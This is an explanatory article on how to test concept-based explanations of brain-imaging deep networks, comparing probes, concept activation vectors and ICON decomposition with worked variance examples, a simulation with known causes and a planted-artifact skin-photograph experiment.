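# Validating concept-based explanations of brain-imaging models by retraining and out-of-distribution testing

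## What does a concept-based explanation claim, and why does the claim need checking?

A concept-based explanation is a set of scores for how important certain named properties, called concepts, are to a trained neural network's predictions. In brain imaging, the network might estimate a person's age from a scan or separate patients from healthy volunteers. The concepts might be the person's sex, income or blood pressure, or the position of the scanner table. Researchers compute these scores largely to find shortcuts, which are concepts that predict the outcome in the training data but aren't part of what the model should detect. Suppose most patients in a study were scanned on one machine and most volunteers on another. A network could then reach high accuracy by recognising the scanner, but this would not help it tell patients from volunteers at a hospital with only one scanner.

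A high score is a claim that the model relies on the concept, meaning that changing the concept's trace in the scan would change the prediction. The common scoring methods measure something else, which often but not always accompanies reliance.

### From a scan to a prediction

A structural MRI scan is a three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy, made up of small cubes (voxels) that each hold one brightness value. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) used scans from UK Biobank, a large British cohort of middle-aged and older volunteers, at 96 × 114 × 96 voxels, or a little over a million values per person. Earlier machine learning needed a person to reduce those values to measurements such as gray matter volume or cortical thickness. Deep networks learn their own features from the raw scan, which is much of their appeal to the field, according to *Deep learning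 interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026). But because no person chose these features, it isn't clear offhand what they mean.

Each layer of the network takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer computes for a scan are its representation of that scan. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines a network whose second-to-last layer computes 1,024 numbers. The last layer, called the prediction layer, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give the output, such as a probability of disease. No layer can add information about the scan that the previous layer lacked. The layers discard some information and rearrange the rest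 until a weighted sum is enough to make the prediction.

None of the 1,024 numbers has a label, so researchers need an auditing dataset to connect them with concepts a person can name. This dataset contains scans that were not used to train the model and for which the researchers know the concepts. Rane and colleagues audited a model that detects binge drinking on 1,246 people and a model that predicts age on 5,000. They supplied 30 concepts for each model, including childhood trauma, reaction time and the date of the scan.

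### Probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest way to score a concept is with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. One runs the auditing scans through the network, records the representation at some layer, and fits a linear model that predicts the concept from that representation, leaving the network itself unchanged. The concept's score is the probe's accuracy on scans left out of the fitting. Rane and colleagues use R² for continuous concepts such as blood pressure and Cohen's kappa for categories such as sex; on both scales, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A probe tests whether the layer contains information about the concept, and it does not use the network's output.

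Concept activation vectors bring the output in. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, begin much as a probe does, by training a linear classifier to separate the representations of examples that have the concept from those of random examples. The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface in the space of the layer's numbers, and the concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the concept. The second step is to ask how the output would change if one nudged a representation a little way in that direction. If f(x) is the representation of scan x, h the rest of the network, which turns f(x) into an output, and v the vector scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

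$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive S(x) means that more of the concept, as the vector represents it, raises the output for that scan. The final score is the share of scans in a class for which S(x) is positive, so a concept with no consistent effect should score near 0.5. Even a meaningless set of examples yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times against fresh random examples, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

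### Encoded and relied on

A layer encodes a concept if one can infer the concept from the layer's representation with better than chance accuracy. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) defines encoding this way for membership of a demographic group. The model relies on the concept only if the rest of the network uses that information, which encoding alone doesn't show.

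Glocker and colleagues used chest X-rays to show that information can be recovered from a network's features even if the network doesn't rely on it. They froze networks trained for other purposes and fitted a new prediction layer to read the patient's sex from the existing features. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was above 0.90 for a disease detector trained on all patients, for one trained only on men, and for a network trained only on everyday photographs. The last two could not have learned from their training data to use a patient's sex for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a good result is necessary but not sufficient for reliance, and compare the procedure to a diagnostic test that misses no cases but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

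Language models allow a more controlled demonstration, because researchers can deliberately make a concept useless for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data (chance was 50%). Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors that the networks started with, since it fell to between 60% and 63% when the researchers started from random vectors instead. A network can therefore encode a concept simply because its initial word vectors did.

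A probe can detect sex in a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. Sex is easy to predict from a brain scan. A network in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025) classified it with an AUC of 1.00 in UK Biobank and 0.85 to 0.91 in three outside cohorts. Sex also correlates with binge drinking, at about 0.23 in Rane and colleagues' sample. Suppose a network detects binge drinking from a real effect of alcohol on brain tissue, and its second-to-last layer holds just two numbers. The first, *a*, tracks the alcohol effect. The second, *b*, tracks head size, which an early layer happened to compute and later layers preserved. The prediction layer applies a weight of 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*. A probe for sex will score well by using *b*, since men have larger heads on average, but swapping the values of *b* between any man and any woman in the sample would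 not change any prediction.

Deleting b would not bring the probe's score down to zero either. In a sample with equal numbers of drinkers and controls, and of men and women, a correlation of 0.23 between being male and drinking means that 61.5% of the drinkers are men, against 38.5% of the controls. If a separates drinkers from controls perfectly, a probe that guesses "man" for every drinker and "woman" for every control is right 61.5% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.23, even though the layer holds only the drinking signal. Sex is a possible shortcut because a network that could read only sex, and called every man a drinker and every woman a control, would also be right about drinking 61.5% of the time. A probe for sex gives a positive score in both networks, though only the second relies on sex.

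One might hope that a concept activation vector would do better, since the output in this example doesn't change at all along b. It does do better if the vector points exactly along b. But head size is a noisy marker of sex, so a classifier trained to tell men from women gains a little by using a as well, and its direction tilts. Say the vector comes out as 0.1 along a and 0.995 along b. The sensitivity is then 0.1 for every scan, and because the final score counts only signs, sex receives a 1, the highest score there is. Retraining against fresh random examples would not expose the error, as the tilt comes from the correlation and returns each time. (Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead of their sign, which would help here.)

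A good part of what an ordinary concept probe picks up seems to be whatever tends to appear alongside the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in photographs. They then collected pictures without the object that each probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those as its positive examples. The second probes learned from no pictures of the object, yet detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two sets of concept vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) add that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, so the conclusion may depend on which layer is inspected.

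This weakness matters in brain-imaging cohorts because many of their variables are correlated. In the UK Biobank data that Rane and colleagues used, age correlates with systolic blood pressure at about 0.4 and with household income at about 0.3, and retired people are older than employed ones. Scan date and scanner table position also correlate, at about 0.5. A network that computes age well therefore provides most of the information a probe needs to predict retirement, and a fair part of what it needs for blood pressure and income, whether or not the network uses any of them. The network might use blood pressure, for example, if high blood pressure leaves marks on the brain that it treats as signs of ageing, but the probe's score would be much the same either way. Collecting more scans wouldn't help, because the correlations exist in the population. A larger sample would only estimate the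 same misleading score more precisely. ICON decomposition, the method Rane and colleagues propose, tries to reduce this problem by scoring all the concepts jointly.

### Why agreement with anatomy is a weak check

Researchers have long checked explanations by asking whether they look right to someone who knows the disease. In a careful example, *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024) trained networks on maps of R2*, an MRI measurement that rises with the concentration of iron in gray matter. The maps came from 226 scans of 117 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease and 226 scans of 219 controls matched for age and sex. The networks' balanced accuracy averaged 75.6% over 30 training runs.

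The researchers explained the best run with concept relevance propagation. This technique divides the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every voxel has a share, called its relevance. It can also map only the relevance that passes through one chosen channel of a hidden layer. The paper uses "concept" for the pattern such a channel responds to. Unlike sex or blood pressure, this kind of concept has no name until somebody looks at the map. In the four most important channels, the highest relevance lay in and next to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The researchers compared this with a conventional region-of-interest analysis, which outlines each structure and compares the measurements inside it. Median R2* in the left putamen, part of the basal ganglia, was 30.1 per second in patients and 27.5 in controls. Published histology studies, which examine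 tissue under the microscope, also report iron building up in these areas in Alzheimer's disease.

The agreement is encouraging, and the matching makes age and sex less likely as hidden explanations. But the difference in iron between the groups shows only that a network could use iron in the putamen, not that this one did. Some of the agreement was also built in, because the training procedure rewarded relevance inside the brain and the researchers kept only models with at least 95% of their relevance there. This explains why the maps were confined to the brain, but not why they highlighted the basal ganglia in particular.

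Later work makes this sort of check look even weaker. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used data from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants to build prediction tasks in which they knew which brain region held the relevant information. In one task, networks predicted the volume of a structure after everything that its volume shares with the rest of the brain had been subtracted. Blanking out that structure made the networks' accuracy collapse, so a correct map had to highlight it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique on which the 2024 maps build, regularly highlighted unrelated regions as well. The paper lists among the possible causes a rule that shifts relevance towards high-contrast edges, and Tinauer and colleagues had applied a rule of that family throughout their network. Siegel and colleagues used other kinds of scan and a different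 network, so their result doesn't overturn the Alzheimer's maps, but it removes much of the reason to trust them without further testing.

They also applied several techniques to a single model that predicts age, and compared people with multiple sclerosis to healthy controls. The ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, mattered more to the model in patients according to one technique and less according to another. An expert could probably find an anatomical reason for either result. Even a map that is faithful to the model shows only which locations the model relies on, not what caused the signal there. As Siegel and colleagues point out, head size, ageing and the scanner affect measurements across the whole brain. A network can therefore use these effects as a shortcut, even in the structure that a neurologist expects to see on the map.

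A better check tests for an effect that would occur only if the model relied on the concept, rather than merely encoding it. Researchers can try deleting the concept from the trained model's layers, but two other tests work with the data instead. In a retraining test, researchers train a new model after removing the flagged concept or breaking its link with the outcome, for example by using a sample in which men and women binge equally often. If the original model's accuracy depended on the concept, the new model should be less accurate.

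In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, researchers keep the trained model unchanged and test it on people selected so that the concept is no longer related to the outcome as it was in training. A model that used the concept as a proxy for the outcome should make larger errors on this group than on a comparable group in which the usual relation holds.

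## How is a long list of correlated concepts cut down to a few?

Probing 30 concepts one at a time in a cohort like UK Biobank will give many scores well above zero. Retraining a network or assembling a special test set for every concept would be slow and expensive, so researchers need a way to choose a few. The ICON decomposition of Rane and colleagues takes the total variance of a layer's representation (how much the layer's numbers differ from person to person) and divides this fixed amount among all the concepts at once. Where two correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns all of it to the one more strongly linked to the representation. The resulting list may be short because the model depends on few things, but this rule alone would also shorten it.

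### The two steps of ICON decomposition

The method uses two tables, each with one row per person in the auditing dataset. Table H has a column for each number that a layer computes. Table C has a column for each concept and one for the outcome, such as age or binge drinking. Rane and colleagues include the outcome so that the method doesn't attribute what the model has learned about it to a concept that merely correlates with it. The outcome also serves as a proxy for any real biological signal that the model has learned but that isn't listed as a concept. The method rescales every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

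Both tables contain columns that correlate strongly with one another, and H may have thousands of them. Partial least squares (PLS) is a standard technique for relating two tables of this kind. It looks for a weighted mix of the concepts and a weighted mix of the layer's numbers that vary together as much as possible across people. The mix of concepts might be mostly age, with some blood pressure and a little income. Formally, PLS chooses two lists of weights, u for the layer and v for the concepts, to solve

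$$\max_{u,\,v} \operatorname{Cov}(Hu,\ Cv) \quad \text{with } \|u\| = \|v\| = 1$$

*Cross decomposition*, in the documentation of scikit-learn, the software library that ICON extends, explains that the solution comes from a singular value decomposition of the covariances between every number in the layer and every concept. The method then subtracts from H everything that the layer mix predicts linearly, subtracts from C everything that the concept mix predicts, and repeats the search on what is left. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. Because each search uses only what the previous ones left, the layer mixes are uncorrelated, and their variances can be added without double counting. Each concept mix is called an "Independent Canonical Concept", which gives ICON its name.

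A mix of age, blood pressure and income is no use to someone who wants to know which of the three matters, so the second step divides each pair's variance among the original concepts. Write $h_i$ for the layer mix in pair i, $\gamma_i$ for the coefficients with which $h_i$ predicts the layer's columns, and E for whatever remains of H after the last subtraction. The total variance of the layer, summed over its columns, is then

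$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2 \operatorname{Var}(h_i) + \operatorname{Var}(E)$$

For each pair, the method fits a regression that predicts $h_i$ from the concepts and adds them one at a time, beginning with the concept that has the largest squared weight in v. Let $D_{ik}$ be the additional variance in $h_i$ that concept k explains when it enters. Statisticians call these increments sequential, or Type I, sums of squares. The importance of concept k at this layer is

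$$\operatorname{Imp}(k) = \frac{\sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2 D_{ik}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

Suppose all the concepts and the outcome together explain a share $R_i^2$ of the variance of $h_i$, so that the increments for pair i add up to $R_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(h_i)$. The unexplained share of the layer is then

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2 (1 - R_i^2)\operatorname{Var}(h_i) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

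If one adds the importances of all the concepts and the outcome to the unexplained share, the $R_i^2$ terms cancel and leave

$$\sum_k \operatorname{Imp}(k) + \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2 \operatorname{Var}(h_i) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)} = 1$$

Unlike probe scores, these scores are therefore all fractions of the same total, at any layer and for both categories like sex and measurements like blood pressure.

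### Two correlated concepts, worked by hand

A brain-age model's prediction is a single number per person. With only one number there is nothing to mix on the layer's side, so PLS finds just one pair, and each concept's weight is proportional to its correlation with the prediction. At this layer ICON amounts to sorting the concepts by the strength of that correlation and entering them into a regression in that order. This is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. (The arithmetic in the examples below is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.)

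Suppose two standardised concepts, a and b, correlate at 0.6, and the activation (the number the network computes) is simply a. Scored alone, b explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance in the activation, although the network doesn't use b. ICON is meant to remove this kind of false alarm. It enters a into the regression first, because a's correlation with the activation is 1. Since a explains all the variance, none is left for b, which scores 0.

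If the activation is a + b, the network uses both concepts equally. The variance of the activation is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. Its covariance with a is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so a alone explains 1.6²/3.2 = 0.80 of the variance, and by symmetry so does b. Whichever concept enters first gets 0.80, and the other gets the remaining 0.20. Because both explain the same share on their own, sampling noise decides which enters first. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that one concept mattered four times as much as the other. For a correlation of ρ the two scores are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, so at 0.95 the second concept would get 0.025 and might well drop off the list.

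Rane and colleagues acknowledge that when concepts overlap, the data don't determine how much of the shared variance belongs to each. Any method therefore has to adopt a convention, and they chose one that reduces false alarms. This seems sensible for someone choosing which concept to test in an expensive experiment. It is riskier for someone who wants to certify that a model has no shortcuts, because a concept that the model uses heavily can still get a low score. The squared weights from the PLS step offer some protection because they show which concepts share variance. When the activation is a + b, the squared weights are 0.50 and 0.50, which shows that the two concepts contribute equally. When the activation is a alone, they are about 0.74 for a and 0.26 for b, even though b's weight reflects only its correlation with a. The weights can therefore show that two concepts are entangled,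 but not which of them the network uses.

The outcome can hide a shortcut in the same way. For example, a model's prediction might be the sum of two uncorrelated shortcuts, each of which correlates with the outcome at 0.65. The prediction then correlates with each shortcut at 0.71 but with the outcome at 0.92, so ICON enters the outcome first and credits it with 0.845 of the variance. It credits one shortcut with 0.02 and the other with 0.13. A shortcut helps a model through the variance it shares with the outcome, and ICON credits that variance to the outcome whenever the outcome ranks first.

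A large share for the outcome is therefore weaker evidence of a real biological signal than it looks. When a model predicts a single number and the outcome is the first concept selected, the outcome's share is the squared correlation between the prediction and the truth, which is a measure of accuracy. Rane and colleagues report that age accounts for about 77% of the variance in their brain-age model's predictions, and that the model has an R² of 0.75 for predicting age in the same 5,000 people. ICON would give age a similar share in any equally accurate model, unless another concept tracked the predictions more closely than age did.

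### Other rules for dividing shared variance

Statisticians have argued for decades about how to divide shared variance, mostly in ordinary regression, and three of their methods are relevant alternatives to ICON's rule. Partial R² gives each concept only the drop in R² when it is removed from the full model, so no concept gets credit for the overlap. Shapley R² averages the sequential method's increments over every possible order of entry. The increments in each order add up to the model's R², so the averages do too, and *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) treats each average as that variable's contribution to the total. The proportional rule also averages over orders, but gives more weight to those in which the early variables explain a lot. The table shows the results of all these methods for the two examples, along with each concept's R² on its own.

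| Rule | Activation = a: scores of a and b | Activation = a + b: scores of the two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 1.00 and 0.36 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Partial R² | 0.64 and 0 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Shapley R² | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 1.00 and 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Proportional | 1.00 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

In these examples, partial R² never gives credit to an unused concept, but when the activation is a + b, it leaves 60% of the variance unassigned. This unassigned share grows with the correlation. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that if two inputs correlate perfectly, removing either one does not reduce the explained variance, so both score 0 even though together they explain everything. In a list of 30 intercorrelated concepts, most can be partly replaced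 by another.

Shapley R² has the opposite weakness. It splits the score fairly between a and b when the activation is a + b, but it also gives the unused b a score of 0.18 when the activation is a. Cho and Joseph show that an unused variable gets ρ²/2 in this situation. When many variables are perfectly correlated, the Shapley rule gives them all the same small score, so a researcher who wants a short list still gets a long one.

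The proportional rule gives the intuitively right answer in both examples. Cho and Joseph also try it on an output that equals x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ is nearly irrelevant but correlates with x₁ at 0.9. The Shapley rule gives x₃ a score of about 0.20, while the proportional rule gives it 0.0000005. Rane and colleagues compare ICON with partial and Shapley R² but not with this rule. The computation required may be one reason to avoid it, since an exact calculation must consider every subset of the variables, and 30 concepts plus the outcome have about 2.1 billion subsets. Cho and Joseph reduce the computation by first screening out variables that add nothing to the prediction.

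Even the proportional rule favors one concept over another when the two are nearly indistinguishable. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) examines two inputs that have unequal coefficients and a correlation approaching 1. The Shapley rule gives each input half of their joint importance, while the proportional rule gives all of it to the input with the larger coefficient. The data hardly distinguish the two inputs in such a case, so they give little support for a confident ranking.

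Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) argues that whether an unused concept should score 0 depends on the causal structure. Suppose that sex affects head size, both are on the list of concepts, and a network uses only head size. Once head size is in the regression, sex adds nothing, so ICON and the proportional rule both give sex a score of 0. That score correctly describes which measurement the network uses. But someone auditing the model for differences between men and women would want to know that sex affects its predictions through head size, and the Shapley rule would at least give sex a positive score.

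As for ICON's own rule, the statistics literature is mostly against it. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, calls sequential sums of squares unacceptable as a measure of importance unless the variables have a natural order, because the scores depend on which variable happens to enter first. ICON avoids the most arbitrary version of this problem, as the order in which somebody typed in the concepts makes no difference. But it takes the order from the data, and the 2007 paper warns that letting an automatic selection procedure choose one order can produce "quite arbitrary allocations". (In fairness to ICON, the 2015 review finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures, and recommends some of them only for a rough assessment.)

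If the PLS weights are unstable, an order based on them will be unstable too. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, a review of studies that used PLS or a related technique, found that most of them fitted and evaluated their models on the same people, so it is impossible to know whether the weights would have been similar in a new sample. The review cites guidelines that recommend at least 10 participants per variable, and some that recommend as many as 50. ICON likewise uses the same auditing scans to find its mixes and calculate its shares. The risk of unstable weights seems small for a single prediction in 5,000 people, and larger for a wide hidden layer in a few hundred. A simple precaution would be to repeat the decomposition on random subsamples and check whether the same concept keeps coming first.

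A different way to shorten a list is to limit the proportion of concepts selected by mistake. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, build a classifier that computes concepts from an image and then predicts the label from them with a linear model. For each concept they generate a fake copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other concepts but is made without using the label. They keep a concept only if its coefficient is sufficiently larger than that of its knockoff. This caps the expected share of false selections, at 10% in their simulations.

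Even with this guarantee, the procedure still selected more than 80% of the concepts in classifiers trained the standard way on real images, because almost every concept had some relation to the label. Xu and colleagues got short lists only after adding a training penalty that pushed the model to use fewer concepts. Correlation is therefore only part of the reason explanations are long. A network may also depend slightly on many concepts, in which case the length of the list depends on how small a dependence one ignores.

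ICON measures dependence as a share of variance, which is a squared quantity, so small dependences look even smaller. Suppose a model predicts age by adding a perfect age signal to one tenth of a standardised blood pressure reading, and the two correlate at 0.4. Blood pressure then gets a score of 0.008. A concept can therefore score below 1% even when its weight is one tenth of the main signal's.

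### What the unexplained share can mean

ICON also measures how much of a layer's variance the supplied concepts leave unexplained, which neither probes nor concept activation vectors do. According to Rane and colleagues, the model may be using something missing from the list, or it may encode a listed concept in a non-linear way, and the method can't yet separate the two. For example, a number in the layer might be high when the scanner table sat unusually far in either direction and low when it was in the middle. A straight line fitted to this relation would be nearly flat, so most of the variance would count as unexplained even though table position was on the list.

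Hidden layers probably have a third source of unexplained variation, which is variation that the rest of the network ignores. In two skin-cancer classifiers that Rane and colleagues audited, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more at every hidden layer, then fell to about 0.55 at one classifier's predictions and 0.42 at the other's. A large unexplained share in the middle of a network is therefore normal and not very alarming. It deserves more attention at the prediction, where all variation is part of the model's output.

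In the brain-age model, about 22% of the variance in the predictions remained unexplained, which Rane and colleagues take as a sign that the set of concepts is inadequate. Researchers use brain-age models mainly for the brain-age gap, the difference between a person's predicted and actual age, which they hope reflects accelerated ageing due to disease. Age explains about 77% of the variance in the predictions, so the other 23% or so is the variance of the gap after correcting for its linear relation with age. The 30 concepts together account for less than one percentage point of that 23%. Nearly all of the variance in the corrected gap is therefore unexplained, and it could come from early disease, noise in the scan or a shortcut missing from the list of concepts.

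The fixed list of concepts can also mislead in a way that the unexplained share doesn't reveal. If a network uses head size but head size isn't on the list, much of the variance due to head size will be attributed to sex, the nearest correlate on the list. The unexplained share will then be too small and the score for sex too high. Rane and colleagues recommend supplying every annotated concept available, which makes this error less likely but also means that each concept can lose variance to more correlated concepts.

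### Reading the scores from layer to layer

Because the shares add up to one at every layer, one can compare a concept's share across layers, from input to output. Rane and colleagues advise looking at this trajectory instead of any single layer. A concept whose share is large in the early layers and then shrinks is probably encoded but not relied on, while one whose share holds steady or grows up to the prediction may be one the model relies on.

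The imaginary binge-drinking network from earlier shows why this helps. Its second-to-last layer holds one number for alcohol's effect on the brain and one for head size. Each number accounts for half of that layer's variance, so sex gets a sizeable score there through its correlation with head size. The prediction layer doesn't use head size, so at the prediction the outcome explains all the variance and sex scores 0.

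In the real binge-drinking model, by contrast, the share for sex grew steadily from the earliest layer and was the largest of any concept at the prediction. In the brain-age model, scanner-related concepts had noticeable shares only in the early layers. Rane and colleagues also decomposed that model at three points during its training. Near the start, the concepts explained only a small part of the representation, and scanner position dominated that part. By the end, the average error on validation data had fallen from 5.90 to 2.90 years, and age dominated the last two layers.

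A trajectory can still mislead, because variance in a hidden layer is not the same as influence on the output. PLS favours directions along which the layer varies a lot, so a concept confined to a small part of a wide layer might get a tiny share even if the next layer multiplies that part by a large weight. Changes in the unexplained share also complicate comparisons between layers. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the total share of the named concepts rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so one concept's share can triple without any change in its standing relative to the others. Some charts leave out the unexplained share and rescale the rest to 100%, so a concept that explains 8% of a layer's variance appears as 40% if all the concepts together explain only 20%.

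ICON is also purely observational. It calculates how a representation varies across people who differ in many ways at once, and it never changes a scan to see whether the prediction changes. Rane and colleagues leave open when the scores can be interpreted causally, and they recommend testing the concepts ICON selects with targeted experiments.

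## Are short explanations right where the answer is known in advance?

Short explanations are mostly right about which concepts to leave out, but less reliable about how much importance to give the rest. In a simulation where the researchers had set the causes, ICON decomposition described the inside of a network more accurately than seven other methods, but it still misallocated between a fifth and a third of the importance.

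Testing an explanation against the right answer requires defining that answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as the features that influence the model's predictions, even if the model is wrong to use them. These features can rarely be identified from ordinary data, because removing a feature from a real image means replacing it with something else, and the replacement may itself change the prediction. Researchers avoid this problem by simulating the images, adding an artifact to real ones, or leaving real images unchanged and choosing an outcome whose source they know.

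### A simulation with known causes

Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws 64 × 64 pixel images from 16 attributes, such as the position and colour of shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 influence the image. Two of the 15 are confounders, which also influence the outcome, as sex might in a real study. The other 13 have no effect on the outcome. The remaining 85 concepts don't affect the image, so changing one would not change any prediction. But 60 of them have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15.

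One more image attribute influences the outcome and stands in for a real disease signal. It isn't on the list of concepts, so a method can attribute predictions to it only through the outcome. The researchers created six versions of the task by varying how strongly this signal and the two confounders affect the outcome. They trained 15 networks on each version, and the 90 networks had balanced accuracies between 71% and 79%.

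Because they controlled the program that drew the images, they could calculate how important each cause z really was to a layer H:

$$\operatorname{Imp}_{\text{true}}(z) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[H \mid do(z)])}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

Here do(z) means setting z to a chosen value while everything else varies as usual. For each value of z, one averages the layer's activations over many images. The true importance of z is the variance of these averages divided by the layer's total variance.

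Each method then received 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts. Rane and colleagues rescaled every method's scores, and the true ones, to add up to 1, and measured the error by total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| \operatorname{Imp}_{\text{true}}(k) - \operatorname{Imp}(k) \right|$$

This is the share of the total importance that would have to move between concepts to make the explanation correct. It is 0 for a perfect explanation and 1 for one that gives all the importance to the wrong concepts.

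| Layer | True importance of the 13 concepts unrelated to the outcome | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 72–84% | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept's own R²) |
| One before the output | 32–46% | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 1–2% | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

An error of 0.34 is large, since even an error of 0.20 can reverse the order of the two leading concepts. For example, if the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, an explanation that gives 30%, 50% and 20% has an error of 0.20. Many small mistakes that leave the order intact could also add up to the same error, so its size alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

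The table also shows that a short explanation isn't always the right one. Two layers before the output, most of the true importance belongs to concepts that are unrelated to the outcome and that the network later discards. A correct explanation of that layer is therefore long and mainly describes what the layer encodes. True importance amounts to reliance only at the output. The correct explanation there is short, because the disease signal and the two confounders account for at least 98% of the importance. However, ICON was no better at that layer than partial R², a much older and simpler measure.

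ICON's advantage in the inner layers came largely from ignoring bystanders, the concepts that correlate with a cause but have no effect on the image. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to such concepts grew 8- to 12-fold. ICON's grew by a factor of 1.2 at most. Partial R² didn't react to the correlation either, but it gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did even when they correlated with nothing. ICON also needed fewer images. Its error levelled off at about 250, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well one layer before the output. Many clinical studies have concept annotations for only a few hundred people, so this is a real practical advantage. (The comparison with probes and concept activation vectors is less clean. As Rane and colleagues point out, those scores aren't shares of variance, so part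 of their error reflects the difference in scale.)

The simulation's design suits ICON in one respect. The 15 concepts that influence the image are independent, so a network never uses two listed concepts that correlate. Whenever two listed concepts overlap, at least one is a bystander, and ICON's rule handles that case well. ICON does worst when a network uses two correlated concepts equally, as in the earlier example where it gave them 0.80 and 0.20. If neither concept causes the other, intervening on each would show equal importance, so ICON's error would be 0.30. Partial R² and the Shapley rule would both have an error of 0 after rescaling. A simulation with correlated causes might therefore rank the methods differently. One would expect correlated causes in brain imaging, where age, blood pressure and head size may all affect the same scan.

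The simulation also only weakly tests whether the regression can attribute a shortcut's importance to the outcome. With two classes of equal size, a balanced accuracy of 76% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between the predicted and the actual class, so the outcome can explain roughly a quarter of the variance in the predictions. In five of the six versions of the task, a single confounder accounted for 56% to 77% of the true importance at the output, so it would normally enter the regression first and retain the importance attributed to it. In an accurate brain-age model, the outcome would usually enter first.

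### Shortcuts planted in photographs of skin

To test on more realistic images than simulated shapes, Rane and colleagues took 24,536 photographs of skin conditions from the ISIC 2019 collection and pasted a picture of a microscope lens into some of those showing melanoma. They trained ten networks, with the lens in 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma photographs. The list of concepts contained the lens, a timestamp and seven artifacts that occur naturally in the collection, such as rulers and band-aids.

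The researchers measured each network's gain from the lens as its balanced accuracy on test images with the lens minus its balanced accuracy on the same images without it. Balanced accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in each of the nine diagnostic classes, averaged across the classes. The gain rose from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 points for the 90% network. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose with it, from about 0% to 43%, although the researchers audited all ten networks on the same images.

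The 43% is a share of the explained variance only. If about 42% of the total variance was unexplained, as at the output of the 40% network, the lens accounted for about a quarter of the total variance in the 90% network's output.

For the 40% network, the gain in accuracy was only about 1.3 points, even though ICON attributed a large share of every layer from the fourth before the output onwards to the lens. These findings are compatible because a network can depend strongly on the lens in a minority of images with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose that a network recognises 70% of melanomas without the lens and every melanoma with it. Planting the lens in 40% of melanomas then raises the share it recognises by 12 points, which is a gain of 1.3 points when averaged over nine classes.

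The researchers used the other two experiments to check for false alarms. In one, they audited the network that had never seen the lens, using test images in which the lens became more common among melanomas, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total score for all concepts in the last two layers throughout. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total. Scores from two versions of concept activation vectors were high throughout and fluctuated.

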